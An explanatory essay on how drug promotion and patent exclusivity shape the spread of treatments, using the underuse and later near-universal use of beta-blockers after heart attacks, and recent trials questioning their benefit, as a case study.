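# Commercial promotion, unpromoted evidence and the speed of clinical uptake

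## Why some treatments have a paid promoter and others do not

Clinical uptake is the share of eligible patients who receive a treatment, or the growth of that share over time. Among treatments with similarly good evidence, some reach most eligible patients within a few years of the decisive trial, while others remain uncommon for a decade or more. One possible explanation is commercial. A company with the sole right to sell a drug earns money on every prescription and spends some of that money to win more. A cheap drug that anyone may make, or a change in hospital routine, usually has no commercial champion (an organisation that profits when a practice spreads and therefore pays to spread it). This spending is called promotion, and it covers sales visits, free samples, journal advertisements, sponsored meetings and advertisements to the public.

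### From trial to prescription

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug tests it in the laboratory and in animals, then in people. The last and largest trials usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the drug is safe and effective enough to sell for a stated use. After approval, insurers decide whether to cover the drug and how much of the price the patient must pay. A doctor has to know that the drug exists, think it is better than what she already prescribes, and write the prescription, which a pharmacist then fills.

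Doctors may prescribe an approved drug off-label, meaning for a use the FDA has not reviewed, but the law largely forbids companies from promoting that use. *Medical Marketing in the United States, 1997-2016* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2019) counted 103 settlements since 1997 in which drug companies paid federal and state governments more than $11 billion in total over off-label or deceptive marketing.

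A patent is a legal right to stop others from making or selling an invention, normally for twenty years from the application. Drug companies apply early, so part of the term runs out before the first sale. Regulators also refuse to approve copies of a new drug for a set period, whether or not a patent is in force. Exclusivity is the whole period in which patents or regulation keep copies off the market. Once it ends, other manufacturers may sell a generic drug, a copy with the same active ingredient. They must show that the body absorbs the copy as it does the original, but they don't have to repeat the clinical trials. Several makers usually enter the market for a widely used drug, and the price falls towards the cost of production, often to a small fraction of the brand's earlier price. Pharmacists in the United States can generally dispense a generic even if the doctor prescribed the brand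 by name, and the pharmacy chooses whose generic it stocks.

In detailing, drug company representatives visit individual prescribers. *Key Features of Academic Detailing* (Yeh, Van Hoof and Fischer, 2016) dates the practice to the nineteenth century and its modern form to the 1940s, when the industry expanded. (Academic detailing is a later adaptation in which educators with no commercial interest make the visits.) The company representative typically presents clinical and brand information about one or a few products in person, and leaves sales materials and samples. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a review of research on these visits, defines them by their purpose of getting the doctor to prescribe, supply or use a specific proprietary drug.

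Drug samples let a doctor start a patient on the drug at once, and they give the representative a reason to come back. *Pharmaceutical marketing*, an article on sampling, cites a survey of 3,167 American physicians in 2003–2004 in which 78 per cent accepted samples. A study from Dartmouth found that representatives had the most access to smaller primary care practices, those outside health systems and those without academic ties.

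### The seller's calculation

The economists Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner published the standard account of how much a profit-seeking firm should spend on promotion in 1954. Their condition reads:

A / (P × Q) = [(P − c) / P] × ε

Here A is spending on promotion, P is the price and Q is the number of units sold, so the left-hand side is promotion as a share of sales revenue. The cost of making and delivering one more unit is c, so (P − c) / P is the profit margin as a fraction of the price. The responsiveness of sales to promotion, ε, is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the firm spends 1 per cent more on promotion.

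The firm's profit is (P − c) × Q − A, where P is the price, c is the cost of each unit, Q is the number of units sold and A is spending on promotion. One more dollar of promotion sells dQ/dA more units, each worth P − c to the firm. The firm should keep spending until those units are together worth exactly a dollar, so that (P − c) × dQ/dA = 1. Multiplying both sides by A / (P × Q) gives the condition that promotion's share of revenue should equal the profit margin, (P − c) / P, times the percentage rise in sales for each 1 per cent rise in promotion. In an invented example, a firm with a margin of 80 per cent, whose sales rise by 0.2 per cent for each extra 1 per cent of promotion, should spend 16 per cent of its revenue on promotion. With a margin of 10 per cent and the same responsiveness, it should spend 2 per cent.

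Rosenthal, Berndt and colleagues (2003), in *Demand Effects of Recent Changes in Prescription Drug Promotion*, give the condition in another form, as the responsiveness of sales to promotion divided by their responsiveness to price. The two forms are equivalent because a firm that sets its own price earns the most when its margin equals one divided by the price responsiveness. The firm can therefore charge far above cost when buyers hardly react to price. This describes prescription drugs fairly well, since the doctor who chooses the drug does not pay for it and the patient often pays only part of the price.

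Rosenthal and colleagues point out that the condition is static. It assumes that promotion affects sales for only one period, but a doctor who takes up a drug this year may go on prescribing it for many. In their figures for 1997–1999, promotion to physicians for Aciphex, an acid-reducing drug approved in 1999, came to about twice the drug's sales, with samples counted at retail value. No one-period calculation with plausible numbers would justify spending that much, but a company with years of exclusive sales ahead of it can treat the spending as an investment. The ratio of promotion to sales was close to zero for Mevacor, an older cholesterol drug whose maker, Merck, also sold the newer Zocor.

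The formula has no term for how much the drug helps patients. That benefit can affect the result only indirectly, if better evidence makes doctors easier to persuade or lets the seller charge more.

Health Action International's *Pharmaceutical Promotion*, a guide from a campaigning network critical of the industry, argues that promotion is concentrated on new, patented medicines because they have higher prices and a patent secures a monopoly on sales. These reasons correspond closely to the two terms on the right-hand side, both of which are small for a generic maker. Its margin is thin because competition has pushed the price close to cost. Its own sales respond weakly because a sales visit can persuade a doctor to prescribe a molecule but does not determine which company's version the pharmacy dispenses. Rivals that paid nothing for the visit therefore make some of the extra sales, which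 economists call a free-rider problem. A generic maker that wants more business does better by offering pharmacies and wholesalers a lower price.

An example with invented numbers separates the two effects. Suppose a sales visit costs $150 and leads a doctor to write ten extra prescriptions. The exclusive brand sells for $200 and costs $20 to make. After exclusivity ends, five generic makers share the market equally. Each sells the drug for $10 and makes it for $8.

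| Who pays for the visit (invented figures) | Margin per prescription | Extra prescriptions it sells | Gross gain | Gain after the $150 visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive brand | $180 | 10 | $1,800 | $1,650 |
| One of five generic makers | $2 | 2 | $4 | −$146 |
| A generic maker with no rivals, same low price | $2 | 10 | $20 | −$130 |
| One of five makers, each with the brand's margin | $180 | 2 | $360 | $210 |

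The brand's maker recovers the cost of the visit with the first extra prescription, while a generic maker would need 375. The thin margin alone rules out the visit here, and a joint fund would not help, because all five generic makers together would earn only $20 from the ten prescriptions. At intermediate prices, free riding becomes the decisive obstacle. If the generic margin were $20, the ten prescriptions would earn the five makers $200 together, more than the visit costs, but the one that paid for it would earn only $40. All five would gain from sharing the cost, but each would gain more if the other four paid.

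Brands have the same problem to a lesser degree. Fischer and Albers (2007) studied 86 drug categories in the American market from 2001 to 2005 and found that detailing enlarges the whole category, so some of the benefit of one company's visits goes to its competitors. A company can accept this loss on a brand because its margin is wide and the doctor's prescription names the brand. A company with almost no competitors in a category may not even need to mention its product. Schwartz and Woloshin found that companies spent $66 million in 2012 on advertisements about shingles that named no product. The linked product was Zostavax, then the only shingles vaccine on the American market.

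### How much sellers spend

Schwartz and Woloshin's review is the most thorough public count of medical marketing in the United States. In their count, spending rose from $17.7 billion in 1997 to $29.9 billion in 2016, both in 2016 dollars. These totals include advertising by hospitals and laboratories. Marketing about prescription drugs and the diseases they treat accounted for $17.1 billion in 1997 and $26.9 billion in 2016.

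| Drug promotion, United States, billions of 2016 dollars | 1997 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Free samples, at retail price | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Detailing | about 5 | 5.6 |
| Advertising of drugs to consumers | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Payments to doctors and teaching hospitals tied to particular drugs (speaking fees, meals, travel and the like) | no data | 0.98 |
| Unbranded disease advertising to consumers | 0.18 | 0.43 |
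| Medical journal advertising | 0.74 | 0.12 |

Samples make up half of the $26.9 billion figure for 2016. The count mostly values them at suggested retail price, but companies bear only the cost of making and distributing them, so the industry actually spent well under that amount. Spending on detailing stayed roughly level over the two decades, and the work still employed more than 70,000 representatives. A 2001 analysis that Schwartz and Woloshin cite put the return on detailing at two to one overall and ten to one for new branded drugs.

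Promotion grew more slowly than American drug spending, falling from 14.7 per cent of it in 1997 to 8.2 per cent in 2016. An earlier study by Rosenthal and colleagues found that promotion rose from $9.2 billion in 1996 to $15.7 billion in 2000, not adjusted for inflation, but stayed at about 14 to 15 per cent of sales. This agrees well with the later figure for 1997. Rosenthal and colleagues also cite a study of 391 major branded drugs in 1999, which found that 95 per cent were promoted by representatives visiting doctors and only 18 per cent were advertised to the public.

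*4 Things You Need to Know About Marketing and Promotion of Medicines*, a leaflet from the drug makers' trade association PhRMA, gives a more recent total of $33.3 billion for 2020, using Schwartz and Woloshin's approach. Of this, $6.6 billion went on advertising to consumers, which had grown to over $10 billion by 2024 according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*. Only the United States and New Zealand allow such advertising. According to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes To Eliminate "Adequate Provision" For Broadcast Prescription Drug Advertising*, the FDA plans to publish a proposal in December 2026 that would require broadcast advertisements to state every side effect and contraindication on the label, making most of them so long that they would be too expensive to run.

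Sellers appear to advertise as the Dorfman-Steiner condition predicts. Consumer advertising rose between 1997 and 2016 in every class of drug except allergy, cholesterol and osteoporosis. Schwartz and Woloshin report that in each of these three classes, the big campaigns ended when the leading products lost patent protection or became available without a prescription, and no campaigns of the same size for newer drugs replaced them. Spending on allergy advertisements fell from $307 million to $35 million.

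### Practices that nobody sells

Much of what improves medical care has no manufacturer. A hospital may get patients out of bed sooner after surgery, or a clinic may ask every patient about smoking. Whoever works out the better routine cannot stop others from copying it or charge them for doing so. The profit margin is therefore zero, and so is the profit-maximising amount of promotion, however readily doctors would respond. Generic drug makers face the same free-rider problem, though they earn a small margin. A hospital that paid to spread its routine would bear the whole cost, while other hospitals and their patients would get the benefit.

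A routine can still attract a commercial promoter if it increases the sale of something. In two of the five years that Schwartz and Woloshin examined, smoking cessation had the largest budget of any unbranded disease campaign, at $27 million in 1997 and $88 million in 2008. The linked drugs were Zyban and Chantix, both sold to help smokers stop. Advice to quit without a drug had no comparable sponsor, and in one study they cite, only 7 per cent of television drug advertisements mentioned any option other than a drug. Hospitals also advertise the services they charge for. Commercial promotion therefore depends on whether someone can collect revenue when a practice spreads, most commonly because it is a physical product. Yeh, Van Hoof and Fischer note that academic detailing programmes, which began with prescribing, now also cover smoking cessation, cancer screening and hospital readmissions,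 with governments, health systems, insurers and non-profit bodies paying for the visits.

### Persuasion, trials and access

A company with an exclusive product has reason to spend on more than persuasion. It also pays for trials, which produce evidence that doctors might act on, and for removing obstacles to access for doctors who are already convinced.

The prospect of exclusive sales gives companies a reason to fund research as well as promotion. Federal law requires drug and device makers to report what they pay to clinicians and teaching hospitals. For 2025, the *Data Overview* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists $9.5 billion in research payments and $3.92 billion in general payments. The general category is an imperfect measure of promotion because it combines meals and speaking fees with items such as royalties, which Schwartz and Woloshin excluded from their own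 count. PhRMA, which publishes its comparison in the industry's defence, puts total research and development in 2020 at $122.2 billion, more than three times its figure for promotion. Nobody has a commercial reason to fund a trial of an old generic that shows promise for a new disease, so if a trial happens, public agencies or charities must fund it.

Coupons are the clearest case of paying for access. The company covers the patient's share of the price, the insurer pays the rest, and the patient no longer has a reason to ask for a cheaper drug. Kaiser Permanente Institute for Health Policy's *Pharmaceutical Marketing 101* (2020) cites a study in which coupons for only 23 drugs raised American drug spending by $700 million to $2.7 billion from 2007 to 2010. Kaiser Permanente is an insurer, so it is among those who pay when coupons raise spending. Free samples are harder to classify, because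 they both persuade the doctor and spare the patient a trip to the pharmacy.

The speed of a drug's uptake is not enough to show whether promotion made the difference. If a patented drug spreads quickly after its maker has run large trials, sent out representatives and paid the patients' share of the bill, any of these could be the reason. Comparing it with an unpatented drug does not isolate the effect of the representatives, since that drug probably has no sponsor to pay for any of these. The end of exclusivity does not isolate it either, because the brand's maker tends to withdraw its representatives, trial funding and coupons at about the time the price falls sharply, and a lower price alone would be expected to raise use.

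## Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers are drugs that dampen the effect of adrenaline and similar hormones on the heart. The heart beats more slowly and with less force, blood pressure falls, and the heart muscle needs less oxygen. By the mid-1970s doctors commonly prescribed them for angina, the chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle. In the early 1980s large trials found that they also prevented deaths among people who had survived a heart attack (myocardial infarction), in which part of the heart muscle dies because a blocked artery cuts off its blood supply. Yet at the end of that decade only about a fifth of eligible older patients in New Jersey received a beta-blocker.

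Companies still had exclusive rights to the main beta-blockers when the trials appeared, and lost those rights one by one over the next dozen years. Use after a heart attack was low while those companies were advertising and rose after most of the advertising had stopped. This sequence fits poorly with the simplest commercial explanation, that doctors neglected the drugs because nobody had a reason to promote them. It is easier to reconcile with another explanation, that companies promoted a competing class of drugs and doctors chose those instead.

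### The trials of timolol and propranolol

The Norwegian Multicenter Study Group published its trial of timolol in 1981. Twenty hospitals in Norway registered all patients aged 20 to 75 who came in with a suspected heart attack, and evaluated 3,647 for entry. They left out 1,763, or 48 per cent. For 18 per cent, the reason was a contraindication, a condition that makes a drug unsafe for a patient. The other 1,884 patients began taking either timolol or a placebo one to four weeks after the heart attack, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Over an average of 17 months, 98 of the 945 patients on timolol died (10.4 per cent), against 152 of the 939 on placebo (16.2 per cent).

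The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial tested propranolol, the oldest widely used beta-blocker. Several earlier trials had tended to favour beta-blockers but were too small to settle the matter, according to *The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT)*, a summary from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the American public body that sponsored the trial. *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (1993), a later analysis of the same data, reports that 31 centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 3,837 people aged 30 to 69 between 1978 and 1980 and randomly assigned them to propranolol or placebo five to 21 days after their heart attack.

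The organisers stopped the trial nine months early because the result was already clear. Over an average of 24 months, 7.2 per cent of the propranolol group died, compared with 9.8 per cent of the placebo group, a relative reduction of about 27 per cent and an absolute reduction of 2.6 percentage points. Doctors therefore had to treat about 38 patients for two years to prevent one death. Sudden cardiac death was also less common on propranolol, at 3.3 per cent compared with 4.6 per cent on placebo. Low blood pressure, tiredness, cold hands and feet, stomach trouble and tightening of the airways were more common on propranolol, but serious side effects were rare. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute recommended at least three years of treatment for recent heart attack patients with no contraindication.

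Both trials were randomised and double-blind, and both counted deaths, an outcome that leaves little to judgement. They tested different drugs in different countries. Few treatments of the time had better evidence. The main gap was in older patients, since the American trial enrolled nobody over 69 and the Norwegian trial nobody over 75, although many heart attacks occur in people above those ages.

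### New Jersey, 1987 to 1991

Soumerai and colleagues (1997), in *Adverse Outcomes of Underuse of β-Blockers in Elderly Survivors*, studied beta-blocker treatment in ordinary practice. They linked hospital records from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans, to records of the prescriptions patients had filled. They found 5,332 people in New Jersey who were alive 30 days after a heart attack and had insurance that covered prescriptions. Of these, 3,737 had no recorded reason to avoid beta-blockers and so were eligible for treatment.

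Only 21 per cent of these patients received a beta-blocker within 90 days of leaving hospital. The share in successive yearly cohorts was 20, 18, 20 and 24 per cent, so prescribing changed little between five and ten years after the trials. Because every patient had prescription coverage, the price of the drugs is unlikely to explain much of the low use.

The patients were almost three times as likely to start a calcium channel blocker as a beta-blocker. Calcium channel blockers are a newer type of drug that relaxes the blood vessels, and doctors also use them for angina and high blood pressure. Patients who took one were less likely to receive a beta-blocker, as were the oldest patients.

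Over two years, beta-blocker recipients died at 0.57 times the rate of other eligible patients, after adjustment for age, other illnesses and social circumstances. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.47 to 0.69. Recipients were also readmitted to hospital for heart trouble 22 per cent less often. Patients who received a calcium channel blocker instead of a beta-blocker had about twice the risk of death (relative risk 1.98, interval 1.44 to 2.72). Soumerai attributes this to the lack of a beta-blocker, since the calcium channel blockers themselves showed no harm. If a drug cuts the death rate to 0.57 of what it would otherwise be, going without it multiplies the rate by 1 / 0.57, or 1.75, which accounts for most of the doubling.

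These death rates come from an observational study, in which doctors decided who got the drug. Doctors may hold back beta-blockers from frail patients, who die more often whatever they take. Insurance records contain diagnoses but not how weak the heart was, how fast it beat or whether the patient smoked, so adjustment can remove only part of this difference. The large size of the effect is another reason for caution. The propranolol trial found a death rate 0.73 times the placebo rate, a ratio above the entire New Jersey confidence interval. Soumerai and his colleagues answer that their estimate agrees with the results for older patients within two large trials. This is somewhat reassuring, although results for subgroups are less certain than those for a whole trial. The benefit in New Jersey was probably real and probably somewhat smaller than 43 per cent.

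The figure of 21 per cent does not depend on any of this, because it is based on a count of filled prescriptions. It could still somewhat understate how often doctors followed good practice. Claims data miss some contraindications that a doctor would see, and they count a patient who never filled a prescription as untreated. But these errors could account for the whole gap only if nearly four out of five apparently eligible patients had a contraindication missing from the claims data or a prescription they never filled. In the Norwegian trial, doctors found contraindications in fewer than one in five of the patients they evaluated.

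Ignorance of the trials does not explain the gap well either. Soumerai and his colleagues pointed out that most cardiologists who answered surveys already believed that beta-blockers saved lives after a heart attack. Many doctors who could have prescribed the drug therefore said they accepted the evidence. But surveys of cardiologists do not show the views of general practitioners, who looked after many of these patients once they were home.

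### Did promotion make the difference?

When the trials appeared, the main beta-blockers still had no generic competition in the United States. Ayerst sold propranolol, Merck timolol, Ciba-Geigy metoprolol and ICI atenolol. The FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors in late 1981, so Merck could promote it for that use. Generic versions of propranolol arrived in about 1985, of timolol in about 1989, of atenolol in about 1991 and of metoprolol in about 1993.

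"Unpatented" therefore describes the drugs only in the later years. For the first few years after the trials, each of the four drugs had an exclusive seller, and three still did in 1987, when the New Jersey data begin. The lack of a company with a financial interest in beta-blockers can hardly explain their underuse that year.

The companies may still have had little interest in heart attack patients. High blood pressure affects far more people than heart attacks do, and patients take medication for decades. A company with a fixed number of sales representatives would naturally have them talk about blood pressure. Propranolol's seller also had only about three years of exclusive sales left when the trial's main results appeared in 1982, too little time to recover a large investment in changing hospital practice.

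Wang, Ausiello and Stafford (1999) provide the best-known count of promotion in this period in *Trends in antihypertensive drug advertising, 1985-1996*. They calculated the proportion of advertising pages that promoted each class of blood pressure drug in 210 issues of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, covering January, April, July and October of each of the twelve years.

| Share of advertising pages in the sampled issues | 1985 | 1996 |
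|---|---|---|
| Calcium channel blockers | 4.6% | 26.9% |
| Beta-blockers | 12.4% | 0% |
| Diuretics (drugs that make the kidneys remove salt and water) | 4.2% | 0% |
| ACE inhibitors (drugs that block a hormone that narrows blood vessels) | 3.5% | 4.3% |

Prescribing for high blood pressure moved the same way over these years, from beta-blockers and diuretics towards calcium channel blockers. Wang and colleagues suggest that advertising could explain why the newer drugs displaced others with better evidence, but they present this as an association, and the data are limited. The count covers advertisements in one journal and leaves out sales visits and samples, on which companies spent much more. It concerns drugs for blood pressure, so it is only indirect evidence about what doctors prescribe after a heart attack. Companies also advertise drugs that they expect to sell well, and they lose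 their reason to advertise when exclusivity ends, whether or not the advertisements influenced doctors.

The advertising explanation doesn't fit the ACE inhibitors well. Doctors prescribed them increasingly over the same period, but their share of advertising pages rose by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Evidently, doctors can start prescribing new drugs more often without a surge of advertising in this journal, either because sales representatives promoted them or because doctors found them better or easier to use.

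The timing also suggests that advertising was not the main influence on beta-blocker use. In 1985 beta-blockers had 2.7 times the advertising share of calcium channel blockers, yet two years later only a fifth of eligible patients in New Jersey were receiving them after a heart attack. By 1996 the sampled issues no longer carried beta-blocker advertisements, and use after a heart attack was much higher than it had been in New Jersey.

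Promotion of the competing drugs remains a plausible part of the explanation. Either a beta-blocker or a calcium channel blocker can treat a patient who leaves hospital with chest pain or high blood pressure. A doctor who has recently heard a lot about a new calcium channel blocker may prescribe it and consider the problem dealt with. The patient's symptoms improve, and the doctor sees no sign that a beta-blocker would also have lowered the risk of dying. If this happened often, calcium channel blockers would probably replace beta-blockers, as they did in New Jersey. The same pattern would appear if doctors chose calcium channel blockers for other reasons, such as a patient's asthma. A researcher could not separate the two explanations without knowing which doctors had received more visits or seen more advertisements, and neither the New Jersey study nor the advertising count includes that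 information.

### Fear of the drug

The most serious rival explanation is that doctors thought beta-blockers were dangerous for many of these patients. A heart attack leaves a scar that weakens the heart, and a beta-blocker makes the heart pump even less forcefully. A doctor could reasonably expect this to bring on heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body. The drugs can also tighten the airways in people with asthma and hide the fast pulse that warns people with diabetes of low blood sugar. The National Quality Forum (NQF), an American body that endorses measures of hospital performance, describes slowing a recovering patient's heart as counter-intuitive to the medical practice of the time.

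The trials had already given evidence against some of these fears. In the propranolol trial, 6.7 per cent of patients in each group developed definite heart failure. In the Norwegian trial, timolol did not bring on heart failure in patients whose mild failure was controlled with other drugs, and patients with stable diabetes responded much like everyone else. But both trials had excluded the patients doctors worried about most, so a cautious doctor could accept the results and still doubt that they applied to a particular patient.

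A large American study addressed that doubt in 1998. According to *Beta blockers*, a trade newsletter's report on the study, Stephen Gottlieb of the University of Maryland and his colleagues studied heart attack patients with conditions that doctors generally treated as contraindications, including advanced age, lung disease, diabetes and low blood pressure. Patients discharged with a beta-blocker had 40 per cent lower mortality than those discharged without one, but only 34 per cent of the sample had received a prescription. The comparison has the same weakness as the one in New Jersey, since doctors presumably gave the drug to the healthier patients within each group. Even so, a difference this large makes it unlikely that the drug was doing widespread harm to patients with these conditions.

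Fear cannot be the whole explanation, because Gottlieb and his colleagues noted that earlier studies had found low use even among young patients with no contraindication, and the eligible group in New Jersey already excluded people with a recorded reason to avoid the drug. Age is a somewhat better explanation for New Jersey, where the oldest patients were the least likely to receive treatment. Nobody had tested beta-blockers in people over 75, so a doctor who did not extrapolate from younger patients was not ignoring a trial. But doctors still gave these patients calcium channel blockers, though no trial had shown that those drugs had a comparable benefit after a heart attack.

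In the editorial *Why Aren't We Using Beta Blockers After Acute MI?*, Weichel (2000), a family doctor, blames the underuse of beta-blockers on overload. She argues that doctors face so much new literature, drugs and technology that a result they accepted years ago does not come to mind when they write a prescription. She says she learns by repetition, and ends by restating the evidence in the hope that it will sink in. A sales representative supplies this kind of repetition every few weeks. Her account therefore suggests that the lack of promotion deprived doctors of reminders more than of information. This fits the surveys of cardiologists, who accepted the evidence when asked, but it fits less well with the years when companies were still advertising beta-blockers heavily.

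### Opinion leaders and a published measure

The Harvard group that studied New Jersey also ran a randomised trial of a remedy, which *JAMA* published in 1998. The researchers randomised 37 community hospitals in Minnesota rather than individual doctors. In 20 of them, they used a survey to find out whose clinical judgement the staff trusted, and recruited those doctors as opinion leaders. The leaders discussed the evidence with their colleagues in meetings and ordinary conversation. They showed how the hospital's treatment compared with that of others, talked through obstacles and helped rewrite the hospital's standing instructions for heart attack patients. The other 17 hospitals received their own performance figures by post.

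Before the trial, in 1992–1993, about 49 per cent of eligible patients in the opinion leader hospitals received a beta-blocker. By 1995–1996, the share had risen by 31 percentage points in the typical opinion leader hospital and by 18 points in the typical control hospital. The use of aspirin, another cheap treatment, in older patients rose by 13 points with opinion leaders and fell slightly without them. The leaders made no difference to the use of clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause serious bleeding and which doctors were reluctant to give to frail patients.

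The random assignment makes this the firmest evidence in the case about what changed doctors' behaviour. It shows that respected local colleagues can raise the use of a drug without a manufacturer's help. Use also rose by 18 points in the control hospitals, which received only a letter. The letter may have caused some of that rise, but more likely practice across the country was already shifting. In the review of such methods that Weichel cites, the effect of opinion leaders varied from study to study, while reminders and educational visits to doctors worked consistently. Printed materials and lectures, from which most doctors get their new information, had little or no effect.

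The other influence was a quality measure, a published figure for how often a hospital or health plan delivers a recommended treatment. In 1996 the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit body that rates American health plans, began collecting data on the share of heart attack patients who received a beta-blocker within a week of leaving hospital. Employers use these ratings when they choose plans for their staff, so a plan with a low score had a financial reason to press its hospitals and doctors to prescribe beta-blockers, which were cheap and no longer earned much for their makers.

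NCQA extended the measure to patients over 75 because of the New Jersey findings, according to the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (1997), which funded the study. The federal agency in charge of Medicare had asked for the change after seeing preliminary results the previous spring. Public money paid for both the main American trial and the study that exposed the underuse, and part of the demand to correct it came through Medicare.

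About two-thirds of heart attack patients were receiving beta-blockers when NCQA's measure of their use first appeared, according to the MDedge medical news report *Outpatient Use of Beta-Blockers to Be Measured*. By 2006 the share was 98 per cent among privately insured members of health plans. NCQA retired the measure in May 2007 because so few plans could still improve.

| Period | Patients | Share receiving a beta-blocker |
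|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | Eligible Medicare patients in New Jersey, within 90 days | 21% |
| 1992–1993 | Eligible patients in the Minnesota hospitals that later had opinion leaders | 49% |
| 1996 | Heart attack survivors when the health plan measure began | about 67% |
| 2006 | Health plan members with Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) | 88% |
| 2006 | Health plan members with Medicare | 94% |
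| 2006 | Privately insured health plan members | 98% |

The rows cover different places and age groups, and some count prescriptions that doctors wrote while the New Jersey figure counts those that patients filled, so they do not form a single series. But the rise is too large for these differences to explain all of it, and much of it came before the measure could have had any effect.

NQF credits measurement with much of the change and quotes NCQA's president, who called it "an essential tool". Measuring quality is the business of both bodies, and there was no unmeasured group of similar health plans for comparison. Results from the Minnesota control hospitals suggest that use would have kept rising anyway. The measure probably made its clearest contribution in the final rise from two-thirds to 98 per cent, which required reaching the doctors and hospitals that a general trend misses.

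Its effect seems to have been narrow. Health plans had come to prescribe the drug to nearly all patients at discharge, which was what NCQA counted. But in the same report, only 72 per cent of privately insured patients, 70 per cent of Medicare patients and 68 per cent of Medicaid patients were still taking it six months after the heart attack. NCQA responded by reporting the six-month figure instead.

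Some commercial promotion continued in these years. AstraZeneca sold a once-daily form of metoprolol without generic competition until 2006, and GlaxoSmithKline had exclusive rights to carvedilol, a newer beta-blocker, until 2007. Both companies promoted their products, largely for heart failure. Their sales visits may have eased doctors' fear of giving beta-blockers to people with damaged hearts, which had limited the use of the older drugs. But the visits can't explain the early part of the rise, because the Minnesota hospitals had already reached 49 per cent by 1993, before large trials had established the drugs as a treatment for heart failure.

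### The evidence changes

Heart attack treatment has changed since 1981. Doctors now usually open the blocked artery within hours by threading a thin tube into it and inflating a small balloon, and patients go home on statins and drugs that prevent clots. More sensitive blood tests also detect small heart attacks that doctors would once have missed. The American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blocker Therapy Following MI the Focus of Late-Breaking Research* (2025) quotes Borja Ibáñez, who presented the largest of the new trials, as saying that the evidence for beta-blockers predates these changes and needed re-examination.

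The new trials group patients by ejection fraction, the share of blood that each beat pushes out of the heart's main pumping chamber. A value of 50 per cent or more is normal, 40 to 49 per cent is mildly reduced, and anything lower is reduced. The trials excluded patients with a reduced ejection fraction, for whom beta-blockers remain standard treatment. *Secondary prevention with beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (2026), a review by investigators from one of the trials, sets out most of the results below. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, and a value below 1 favours the group named first.

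| Trial, country and year | Patients | Comparison | Hazard ratio for the main outcome (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPITAL-RCT, Japan, 2018 | 801 | Carvedilol or none | 0.75 (0.47–1.16) |
| REDUCE-AMI, mostly Sweden, 2024 | 5,020 | Beta-blocker or none | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) |
| REBOOT, Spain and Italy, 2025 | 8,438 | Beta-blocker or none | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK, Norway and Denmark, 2025 | 5,574 | Beta-blocker or none | 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |
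| ABYSS, France, 2024 | 3,698 | Stopping or continuing | 1.16 (1.01–1.33) |

The results look contradictory, partly because the trials counted different outcomes and partly because they mixed patients with normal and mildly reduced ejection fractions. Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues (2025), in *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction*, dealt with both problems by pooling the individual records of 17,801 patients with a normal ejection fraction. Over a median of 3.6 years, 8.1 per cent of those assigned to a beta-blocker died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, against 8.3 per cent of those assigned to none. The hazard ratio was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07), and for death alone it was 1.04 (0.89 to 1.21). New heart attacks were slightly less common with the drug, but the difference could be due to chance.

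Rossello, Prescott and colleagues (2025), in *β blockers after myocardial infarction with mildly reduced ejection fraction*, did the same for 1,885 patients with an ejection fraction of 40 to 49 per cent. Here the drug did help, as the rate of death, new heart attack or heart failure was 32.6 per 1,000 patients a year with a beta-blocker and 43.0 without (hazard ratio 0.75, interval 0.58 to 0.97). The size of the benefit is uncertain because this group is much smaller and the interval almost reaches 1. However, a benefit is consistent with the established one for patients with weaker hearts.

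All of these trials were open-label, so patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug. Between 11 and 18 per cent of patients in the pooled trials had switched groups by six or twelve months, which makes the groups more alike and can hide a small benefit. The trials also left out many patients whom doctors see every day. In BETAMI-DANBLOCK, about half the people screened were ineligible even though their ejection fraction was above 40 per cent, mainly because they had another reason to take a beta-blocker, such as an irregular heartbeat. The finding of no benefit applies to people with a normal ejection fraction and no other reason to take the drug.

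The evidence is less settled on whether people who have taken the drug for years should stop. In the French ABYSS trial, patients who stopped did worse overall, but only because they were admitted to hospital more often for heart and circulation problems; deaths and new heart attacks did not differ. Everyone knew who had stopped treatment, and that knowledge can influence admissions more easily than deaths. Howard (2026), in *After a heart attack, beta-blockers are often a lifelong medicine*, reports a South Korean trial of more than 2,500 stable patients who had taken a beta-blocker for at least a year. Death, another heart attack or a hospital stay for heart failure occurred in 7.2 per cent of those who stopped and 9 per cent of those who continued.

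### Was the underuse of the 1980s right after all?

The patients in the two periods were too different for the new trials to vindicate the New Jersey doctors. In the propranolol trial, 9.8 per cent of the placebo group died in two years, or about 5 in every 100 per year. In the pooled modern trials, about 1 in 100 untreated patients died per year. If propranolol still cut deaths by 27 per cent, doctors would have to treat roughly 180 patients for two years at the modern death rate to prevent one death, compared with 38 in the original trial.

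The relative benefit seems to have shrunk as well, since the modern confidence interval for death excludes a reduction of 27 per cent. One reason, according to Kristensen and colleagues, is that patients whose ejection fraction stays normal have probably had a smaller heart attack and have less scarring. Dangerous heart rhythms tend to start in scarred muscle, and preventing them was one of the main ways beta-blockers saved lives. In 1981 a blocked artery usually stayed blocked, so more of the muscle died and the drug had more of these rhythms to prevent.

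An eligible patient in New Jersey in 1988 was therefore much closer to the patients in the old trials than to those in the new ones. Not prescribing the drug was a mistake given the evidence doctors had, and the drug would most likely have helped. Doctors also gave no sign of anticipating the new trials, which support reserving beta-blockers for people with weak hearts. In New Jersey, patients with heart failure were less likely than others to receive one.

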